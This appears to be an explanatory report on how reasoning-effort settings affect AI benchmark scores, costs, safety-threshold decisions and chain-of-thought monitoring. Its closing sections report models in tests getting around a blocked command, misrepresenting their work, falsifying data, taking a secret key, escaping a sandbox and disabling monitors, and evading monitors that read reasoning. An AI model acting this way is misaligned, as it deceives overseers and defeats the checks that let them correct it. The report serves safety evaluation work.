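Developers don't share a scale for effort levels. In the Rails test, going from the default to the highest level multiplied the reasoning tokens per step by about 3 to 8 for OpenAI's models. The increase was about 60% for Claude Opus, 25% for Grok and 3% for Gemini.

Gemini's score fell by 5 points at the higher setting, but that setting barely increased its reasoning, so the test shows almost nothing about how Gemini responds to more reasoning. When the two models are compared at "highest effort", Luna has changed its behavior completely and Gemini has hardly changed.

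The same effort label can also rank differently on different models. High is the top level on Gemini 3.8 Flash but the third of five on GPT-6.1 Sol. Default settings aren't comparable either. GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 run at max by default, so the default scores in the Rails test are for those two models at max and Luna at medium.

Effort labels can also change meaning within one product line, as they did between Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic advises developers who switch to the newer model to test the effort levels again rather than keep their old setting, and it gives the same advice for switching from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. A chart that compares successive Sonnet models at "high" therefore shows the combined effect of a better model and a redefined setting.

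Even careful studies can leave an effort label unclear. McFadyen and colleagues list their Claude models' effort as xhigh, but none of the Claude models in their main experiment had a level with that name. The label may come from their testing software.

*Chartography* (2026), a test of how well models read professional charts, compares 12 model families at a default and an "elevated" setting. The elevated setting is max, xhigh, high or adaptive thinking at max, depending on the developer. The comparison can help someone choose a setting for one of those models, but an average across the 12 wouldn't measure the effect of any particular increase in reasoning.

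Differences between effort labels don't always affect the ranking. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can tell which meaning a word has in a sentence. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 offered an xhigh setting, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped at high. When the researchers compared all three at high, GPT-5.5 scored 95.2%, Gemini 94.9% and Opus 94.2%, the same order as when each model used its best setting. The scores were all close together and near the maximum, so matching effort more exactly would probably not have revealed much.

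### What a request has to specify

*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) treats each request to a model as a contract. The terms include the model requested and the model served, the effort level, the output cap, the class of service, the prompt, the prices and the date. If any of these changes, the buyer may get a different result or pay a different price.

If a request leaves out the effort level, the effect depends on the model. When Moon checked in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna defaulted to medium. Anthropic's documentation listed high as the default for Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. It also said that if the request didn't mention thinking either, thinking was always on for Fable 5, optional for Sonnet 5 at the model's discretion, and off for Opus 4.8. Two reports of a Claude model "at default effort, high" could therefore differ in whether the model was allowed to think.

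In the main experiment, Moon gave Sonnet 5 the 30 problems of the AIME 2026 mathematics competition ten times, five with effort explicitly set to high and five with no effort level. Requests with the explicit setting cost an average of $0.080 each and the others $0.070, a difference of about one cent (95% interval: 0.2 to 2.0 cents). The model gave 139 correct answers out of 150 with the explicit setting and 137 without it, and Moon detected no difference in accuracy.

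The gap in cost is puzzling because Anthropic says that setting the default level explicitly produces exactly the same behavior as omitting it. Moon's design can't rule out other causes. Moon always queued the explicit request ahead of its partner, so a short-term change in the service could have affected the two groups differently. The gap could also be due to chance, since a few long responses can shift an average a lot, and with 30 problems the interval may be less reliable than it looks.

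If Anthropic's description is correct, the experiment in effect compared one setting with itself and still found a 15% difference in cost. A small comparison between real effort levels could therefore show a cost difference that the setting didn't cause. The cost of a single problem could vary far more. On one problem at explicit high effort, the cheapest wrong answer cost less than a tenth of a cent, and the only correct answer cost 39 cents.

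Moon's results cover one model, one kind of problem and one day. The model answered more than 90% of the questions correctly under both conditions, which left little room for accuracy to improve. The interval for accuracy includes a gain of up to 4.7 points from the explicit setting, so the experiment doesn't show that the two kinds of request perform equally well.

### Which summary to report

An evaluator who has measured several effort levels still has to decide what to publish. The main options suit different readers.

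| Summary | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score at default effort | People who never change the setting | The developer chooses the level and can change it |
| Score at maximum effort | People with hard problems and little concern about cost | Most users don't pay for this level, and it may not be the best one |
| Score at a fixed cost | Buyers with a set budget | The ranking may be different at another budget |
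| Cost of reaching a fixed score | Buyers with a minimum standard | A model that never reaches the score has no result |
| Whole curve | Anyone who can choose the setting | It takes many runs, and readers still have to choose a point on it |

In the Rails test, the models' ranking depends on how they are compared. Astra leads at both default and maximum effort, but the order of the other models changes. At a roughly fixed cost of $150 to $220, Astra succeeds in 35% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 28%, Gemini in 23% or 28% depending on its effort level, and Muse Spark in 10%. The cheapest option that succeeds in at least 25% of runs is Luna, at $29.

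METR also describes a way to combine score and cost into one figure when the user can say what success is worth. Suppose each successful run is worth V dollars and the user makes only one attempt at each task. The expected value of a run is then:

value = chance of success × V − cost of the run

For Luna at max, that is 0.27V − $0.49, and for Astra at max it is 0.53V − $6.63. The two are equal when V is about $23, so Luna is the better choice for work worth less than that and Astra for work worth more. Astra at its default level comes to 0.35V − $2.50, which is never the highest of the three. The calculation leaves out the time a person spends checking failed work, and including it would favor Astra.

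Moon divides cost by the number of successes, which avoids having to put a value on a solved task. At max effort, Luna costs about $1.80 per success and Astra about $12. But this figure doesn't show that Astra succeeded twice as often. Running Luna more times may not make up the difference, because it may keep failing the same tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of score against budget and comparing generations of models over the same wide range of budgets. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a 2026 machine learning conference, OpenAI's Noam Brown also proposed curves, arguing that single-number benchmarks obscure what models can do. Unlike a single number, a curve that is still rising at its last point shows that the highest score isn't the model's limit.

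A curve is expensive to produce, however. The Rails researchers spent about $2,250 on the default runs and $4,100 on the highest-effort runs, which gave them only two points for most models. UK AISI is trying to reduce the expense by predicting results at large budgets from cheaper runs. It also wants to define a "minimum informative budget" for a test by checking whether a larger budget still lets the model solve more tasks.

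A curve also averages over tasks. Sun and colleagues showed that a model can score higher overall at a higher effort level yet fail tasks it solved at a lower one. Similarly, UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### The case for a single number

Most people who use a chatbot or a coding tool won't study a curve of score against effort. They want to know which model to try first, and many never change the default effort. The score at the default level is the most informative single number for them because it measures the product they will use, while the maximum score measures a slower and more expensive service.

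METR accepts a single raw score when performance hardly changes with spending, provided the evaluator allowed a reasonable amount. HealthBench fits this description in the UK AISI study, where 16,000 tokens gave nearly the same score as 10 million. A full curve for such a test would cost more to produce without giving readers useful information.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* makes a broader case for the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one score. The company says the index may not apply to every use but calls it a more useful overall comparison than any other. A user with no particular task in mind probably learns more from such an average than from nine separate curves.

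A single score is most useful when reported with the effort level and cost per run. "28% at medium effort, $2.90 per run" is nearly as easy to read as "28%", and users can see from it what performance and cost to expect. The effort level is necessary because default levels change, as Anthropic's did between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

A single score is least useful to users whose tasks resemble those on which Luna went from 0% to 27%. They would need at least a second score at a higher effort level to know whether raising the effort is worth trying.

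### What leaderboards report now

Many published results still leave out the test conditions. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources, including developers' announcements, research papers and leaderboards. Forty-two reported no token budget, 47 no time limit and 57 no cost limit. More than half didn't report how many times the model ran each task.

The same study describes the conditions used by Epoch AI, the research group that runs the FrontierMath benchmark. In late 2025, Epoch AI raised its limit from 100,000 to 1 million tokens per problem, with one final answer and 30 seconds per tool call. These conditions make its results easier to interpret, but scores from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. The new limit was also too small to show everything the models could do, since a further tenfold increase added an average of 11.7 points in the UK AISI study.

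**METR**'s best-known measure is also a time horizon, but it uses a 50% success rate rather than the 80% in UK AISI's estimate. METR gave models enough tokens for their success rate to level off, so the time horizon reflects roughly the flat end of the curve. In July 2026, METR introduced an "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same amount of money. This measure uses the whole curve, and it doesn't depend on effort labels because it compares agents and people by how much they spend. But it has no finite value if the agent outperforms people at every budget.

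ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests models on unfamiliar puzzles and games, comes closest to publishing curves. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost per task and connects the points for the same model at different reasoning levels. Readers can see whether a higher level improved the score or only increased the cost.

Under its testing policy, ARC Prize calculates costs from public retail prices and explains why when it doesn't publish results for a particular level. For its newest test, it uses two harnesses and labels their results separately. One is minimal and treats all developers alike, while the other uses each developer's own tools for managing long conversations. Readers can therefore compare models under equal conditions and also see how each model does with its developer's tools.

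ARC Prize caps spending at $10,000 per run, which limits the curves at the expensive end. It also doesn't average several runs, so a small rise or fall between two levels may be due to chance. Service failures such as timeouts are more common at high reasoning levels, so those levels are the most likely to be missing. When a model can't produce a complete set of answers, the leaderboard counts the unfinished tasks as wrong.

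Artificial Analysis puts the effort level next to the model's name, as in "Claude Opus 4.8 (max, 56)", where 56 is the score. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) added the average cost, time and number of output tokens per task for every model. With these figures and the effort label, readers can see how much extra money, time and output a model needs to gain more points, even when two developers use the same label differently.

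The company gives reasoning models the largest output cap their developers offer, which reduces the risk of truncated answers. It also limits the number of turns, such as to 500 for its office projects and 50 for tasks in business software. For most tests, it counts only the first attempt and averages the scores from any repeated runs.

Some of the tests use other models to grade answers, and those models have effort settings too. For one part of the office projects score, Artificial Analysis specifies as graders Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort, GPT-5.5 at high and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high. Changing a grader's effort could therefore change a model's score even if the model itself stayed the same.

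Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* has a chart of progress over time that shows only the highest-scoring effort level of each model. This is a reasonable way to show how the best available results have changed, but it slightly favors models with more levels. If five levels were equally good and each measured score had a random error of about 1 point, the highest of the five would overstate the true score by an average of 1.2 points.

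## At what effort should safety evaluations test a model?

A safety framework is a developer's policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company must do if a model has them. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates models as High or Critical in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement. OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, so the model needed safeguards even when used by OpenAI's staff. The company encrypted the model's weights, tightened its isolation and began monitoring all its tool use.

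A model can score below a safety threshold at one effort level and above it at another. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 50% on a hacking test, and its new model scores 38% at default effort and 57% at max. If the company tests only at default, it will release the model without those safeguards, even though customers can select max.

The effort level matters less when a model succeeds at a task, because success at any level is evidence of the ability. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra got full marks even at the lowest effort OpenAI tested, so more effort couldn't have raised its score, though OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of these flaws in training.

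Effort matters most when a model scores just below a capability threshold. Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research (78.05%), which is below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability in AI self-improvement. Each additional bug solved would have added 2.4 percentage points. GPT-6.2 Astra, released eleven weeks later, met the High threshold, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

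Anthropic also had a close result on its threshold for AI research, which is a doubling in the rate of progress. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that the estimate for Claude Mythos 5.2 was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic first decided that the model hadn't triggered the threshold. A day after the release, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. When an estimate is this close to a threshold, ordinary choices about how to run the tests can decide the outcome.

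How evaluators score refusals can also affect whether a model reaches a safety threshold. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, where OpenAI's threshold was 80%, Astra scored 63%, or 90% if its refusals counted as correct answers. More reasoning won't show what a model knows if it refuses to answer, so OpenAI also runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version that rarely refuses.

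### Settings in recent system cards

OpenAI used different settings for different safety tests of GPT-6 Astra.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Effort or budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a real browser and operating system | Ultra effort, up to 64 subagents | Working attacks on both |
| ExploitBench | Several effort levels, five attempts per flaw | 100% at the lowest level tested |
| SRE-Bench (analyzing programs without their source code) | One attempt and four attempts | 99.2% with four |
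| Respecting restrictions and reporting honestly | Max effort | Fewer failures than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Apollo Research's deception tests | Xhigh and max reported for awareness of being tested | Frequent awareness, little deception |

The browser and operating system test used Ultra, a setting above the five effort levels that OpenAI sells for Astra through its developer service. It also used subagents, which are further copies of the model working on parts of the job, and these multiplied the computation again. Experts supervised the runs for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into a browser build after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build lacked some standard protections. Astra then needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Breaking into the operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI reports the hours and the number of subagents for these runs,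 but not the total number of tokens.

Some of the other tests had tighter limits. In one, OpenAI gave Astra five hours on one processor to improve a small language model through further training, half the time allowed in the full version. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound.

Developers haven't always tested the strongest setting they sell. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it did not repeat its safety evaluations on the pro version, which ran the same model with parallel computation. It considered the ordinary version's results strong proxies for the pro version's. The system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking likewise did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. By contrast, Google published a separate model card in August 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google reported that Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with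 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The ordinary version of a model is a reasonable proxy for a version that runs parallel attempts if its score is far from the threshold. It is a poor proxy when the score is close, because parallel attempts can raise the score as much as a new effort level does.

Effort levels are of little use in describing another kind of test, in which people work with the model. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of experts attempt biology tasks within 16 hours. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. The budget in such a trial is mostly human time. Participants can also rephrase a question or notice a bad answer, which an automated test at max effort doesn't capture.

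### What the rules require

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests that use the highest-capability tier of system settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that seldom refuses. These tests are meant to approximate the most capability that the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could elicit.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, required testers to allow for the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. Matching an attacker's resources could mean testing with a budget well above the top effort level or below it, depending on the attacker.

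The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, explicitly covers inference compute. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to reduce the risk of underestimating a model, for example by adapting its computation during tests. Their elicitation must at least match what relevant attackers could realistically achieve, and must also match how they expect customers to use the model. Their evaluation teams need enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Signatories can also use a change in inference compute to trigger a new, lighter round of testing.

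None of these rules specifies a number of tokens or an effort level. A fixed setting would soon be out of date, since the same level can mean different amounts of reasoning on successive models. But without one, two developers can both claim to follow the Code with budgets that differ a hundredfold, and outsiders would see the difference only if both published their budgets.

Outside evaluators ask for that disclosure, and McFadyen and colleagues consider it especially important when the result bears on safety or policy. But evaluators' time with a model can be short. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and UK AISI couldn't finish its agentic tests of how easily monitors could follow the model. Testing at all five effort levels would have taken roughly five times as many runs.

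### Beyond the highest setting

Testing at the highest effort level offered has practical advantages, since anyone with an account can repeat the test and the result describes a setting customers can buy. The top level doesn't always score best, so an evaluator should also test at least the level below it. But this still tests only single runs, and attackers can run the model repeatedly.

The outside testing company Irregular ran Astra repeatedly on ten long hacking scenarios. Astra's average success rate was 59%, but it solved nine of the ten at least once. The second figure matters more for an attacker who can keep trying.

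Retrying matters even more when an attack has several stages. Suppose it takes five steps, and the model completes each one 70% of the time. The chance that a single run completes all five is:

0.7⁵ = 17%

If the attacker can see when a step has failed and can try it up to three times, the chance of completing each step rises to 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and the chance of completing the attack becomes:

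0.973⁵ = 87%

Both cases use the same model and effort level. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that a failed attempt doesn't alert the defenders, so it overstates what many real attackers could do.

Counting the best of many attempts also assumes that the attacker can recognize success. In hacking this is often easy, because the attacker can see whether the attack gave access. In biology, a novice may discover that a procedure is flawed only after weeks in a laboratory, so ten different answers from the model could be no more useful than one. Tests that count the best of many attempts are therefore more informative about cyberattacks than about biological weapons.

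Falling costs are another reason to test with very large budgets. With four attempts per problem on SRE-Bench, Astra solved 99.2% using about a quarter of the output tokens that GPT-5.6 Sol needed to solve 68.7%. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra, assuming equal prices per token. An ability that only a government could afford to use in one model may be affordable for a small group a generation later. Testing the earlier model with a large budget gives defenders some warning, although the developer will test the later model anyway.

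When evaluators test a model beyond the settings offered to users, the main difficulty is deciding where to stop. More attempts can always raise the chance of a lucky success, so if a framework counted any success, however many attempts it took, every model would eventually cross the threshold.

Limiting the budget to what a realistic attacker could afford provides a stopping point, but at current prices it excludes very little. The largest budget in the UK AISI study was 100 million tokens. At the prices OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra, that many tokens would cost:

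| If all the tokens were | Price per million | Cost of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.40 | $40 |
| New input | $8 | $800 |
| Output | $40 | $4,000 |

A real run would mix all three, so its cost would fall somewhere in between. Criminal groups can pay that, and some use stolen accounts. Budget mainly constrains individuals with little money and campaigns that need thousands of such runs.

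Safeguards, as well as money, limit what someone can do with a developer's service. OpenAI expects that a novice would need repeated, tailored help across many steps to make a biological weapon, so it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to interrupt the process. Allowing unlimited attempts in an evaluation is the right way to measure the model's ability without those defenses, but the remaining risk to the public also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets before losing the account. The developer of an open-weight model can't ban people who run it themselves, so the case for testing it with very large budgets is stronger.

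McFadyen and colleagues see a use for results at large budgets, which indicate what well-resourced attackers could do, and at small budgets, which indicate how many other people could do it too. The highest effort level available to customers seems a sensible minimum for a decision about a threshold. If the model fails at that level but its score is still rising, the evaluator has good reason to keep raising the budget until the score levels off or the cost exceeds what any plausible attacker could afford.

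### Thresholds based on training compute

Some laws require safety testing for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and places extra duties on its provider, if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

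Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that training-compute thresholds become much less useful when models can improve by thinking for longer. Training compute was useful to regulators because it predicted ability and developers could measure it before release. If users can make a model more capable by paying for more inference, a model below the threshold can perform like one above it. The extra computation happens after the regulator has classified the model, and the amount varies by user.

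Suppose, for illustration, that ten times more inference improves performance as much as three times more training. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations is below the EU's threshold. But given ten times the usual inference, it would perform like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold.

Ord also discussed using inference during training. A developer can have a model reason at length, then train it on the results so that it reaches similar answers with less reasoning. Repeating the process could produce a very capable model without an unusually large initial training run.

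Ord thought some of the consequences could be good for safety. If the best performance requires expensive inference, fewer people can afford it at first, and someone who steals or downloads a model's weights still has to pay to run it.

One reply is that a training compute threshold was only meant as a first filter. Heim and Koessler argued this before Ord's essay, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They proposed using training compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, then using capability tests to decide what safeguards each one needs. This answers the complaint that training compute is a poor measure of danger, but it doesn't help with a model that the filter misses, which is the case that worried Ord.

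The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its capabilities. Its 2025 guidelines count computation used to generate synthetic training data toward the total, and California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These rules cover much of the inference done during training, but not the inference that users pay for.

How much that omission matters depends on how well extra computation at inference can replace training, and the evidence is mixed. Extra reasoning didn't raise GPT-6 Luna to the level of the larger GPT-6 Sol on Argo-Bench, but it did raise GPT-5.6 Luna to about the level of Gemini 3.8 Flash on the Rails test. OpenAI doesn't publish how much computation it used to train these GPT models, so neither result shows how much inference computation it takes to replace a given amount of training.

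UK AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large inference budgets partly supports training-compute thresholds. If inference multiplies the capability gained in training, the models with the most training will remain the most capable when everyone can use large inference budgets, and the thresholds will still cover them. But the capability of a model trained with 10²⁵ operations won't stay fixed, so an unchanged threshold that once covered every dangerous model could later miss some.

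### Testing conduct at everyday settings

In tests of propensity, the highest effort level is not necessarily the worst case. In the tests described earlier, raising the effort made some models cheat more and others behave better.

OpenAI ran many of its alignment tests of Astra at max effort. In one test, after a second model blocked a risky command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by trying something similar, while Astra never did. In honesty tests, Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and failed to disclose that a search tool was unavailable ten times as often.

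Most people don't use max effort. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi notes that Anthropic recommends running Claude Opus 5.5 at medium for most tasks. At medium, a model may skip a check and then report that the work is finished, and a test at max effort could miss this failure. The difference between two models can also depend on the effort level. OpenAI found that Astra's improvement over Sol in factual accuracy was largest at very low reasoning settings.

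The rate of misconduct that the public meets is an average over the levels people use:

overall rate = sum of (share of use at each level × rate at that level)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.2% of tasks at medium effort and 1% at max, and that 90% of use is at medium and 10% at max. The overall rate is then 0.28%, and a test at max alone would overstate it more than threefold. If the two misbehavior rates were swapped, the overall rate would be 0.92%, but the same test would give only 0.2%.

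OpenAI's deployment simulation comes closer to ordinary use. The company took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' coding sessions, kept each earlier conversation as it was, and had Astra and Sol each write the next turn. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged turn, Astra took a secret key from a running service to read workplace messages. OpenAI describes the harness and system prompt, but not the effort level. Replaying each task at the effort level the employee chose would make the simulation more realistic.

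A model may also be less likely to suspect it is being tested in such a simulation than in a purpose-built test. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with about half of Apollo's samples at max effort. Both the tasks and the settings differed, so it is unclear how much of that gap is due to effort.

Testing at several effort levels takes many runs when misconduct is rare. In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, an evaluator who made 100 runs would have an 84% chance of seeing no falsification, and one who made 1,000 would still have an 18% chance. Dividing a fixed number of runs equally among five effort levels therefore risks finding nothing at any of them. Putting most of the runs at the most commonly used levels and fewer at the extremes would be more efficient.

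Some of those runs should still use the top effort level, because developers often use it in their own capability tests, and a model can do harm during a hacking test. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

The wording of the task can matter more than any setting. In UK AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

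### Is a model easier to monitor at higher effort?

Developers use a second model, called a monitor, to check an agent's reasoning for misconduct. At low effort, the agent produces less reasoning to check. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect on monitoring in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). After an agent performed a task, a monitor answered a question about the agent's behavior, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer or whether it had cheated on a coding problem.

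The score OpenAI uses for these tests combines two rates:

score = share of real cases detected × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that detects 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the innocent cases.

Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore choose between a large model at low effort and a smaller one at higher effort that performs equally well. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation overall. They called this extra computation the "monitorability tax".

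The tax can be modest in money. Suppose GPT-6 Astra solves a problem with 2,000 output tokens at $50 per million, and GPT-6 Sol needs 15,000 at $10 per million (the token counts are invented). Astra's answer costs $0.10. Sol's costs $0.15, or 50% more, and gives the monitor up to 7.5 times as much text to examine. On many hard tasks, though, the smaller model won't match the larger one at any effort level.

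Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning grew longer. The gap was especially large at medium effort, because Astra wrote much less reasoning than Sol and more often wrote little or none. A developer who keeps the same effort level when moving to a newer model may therefore give the monitor less to read.

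Astra can also do more than Sol without written reasoning. UK AISI estimated that, without it, Astra has a 50% chance of solving a mathematics problem that takes a human 30.9 minutes, while Sol has the same chance on one that takes 3.6 minutes. However, Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

Misbehavior is probably harder for a monitor to catch at low effort. OpenAI gave Astra ordinary coding tasks with a secret instruction to break out of its sandbox, the restricted area it was working in, and switch off a monitoring process. A monitor that was given only Astra's reasoning missed the escape more often at low effort. At higher effort, Astra had more opportunities to reveal the secret task. The same happened when OpenAI told Astra to sabotage the company's simulated services.

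However, higher effort doesn't guarantee more reasoning to read. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, some successful attacks at the highest effort levels contained no reasoning. Astra also follows instructions about how its reasoning should look much better than its predecessors do. With about 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it complied 61% of the time, compared with 16% for Sol and 2% for GPT-5.5.

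Monitors have done better when they can also see the model's actions. One with the full record caught every successful attack on the planted target and every sandbox escape. OpenAI also asked Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems that it needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve while it was writing software, and a monitor with the full record always noticed. Astra seems unable to hide long reasoning inside ordinary text, so the greatest risk comes from harmful tasks that it can complete with little reasoning and innocent-looking actions.

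According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading monitors that read only its reasoning, in at least some tests. Tests of a monitoring system should therefore include the lowest effort at which the model can still do the harmful task, even if capability tests use the highest.

The monitor also has an effort level. Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor did better when it reasoned for longer, and that the extra reasoning helped more when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. OpenAI monitored Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol at an effort between high and xhigh. At a lower effort, the same monitor might have missed more.
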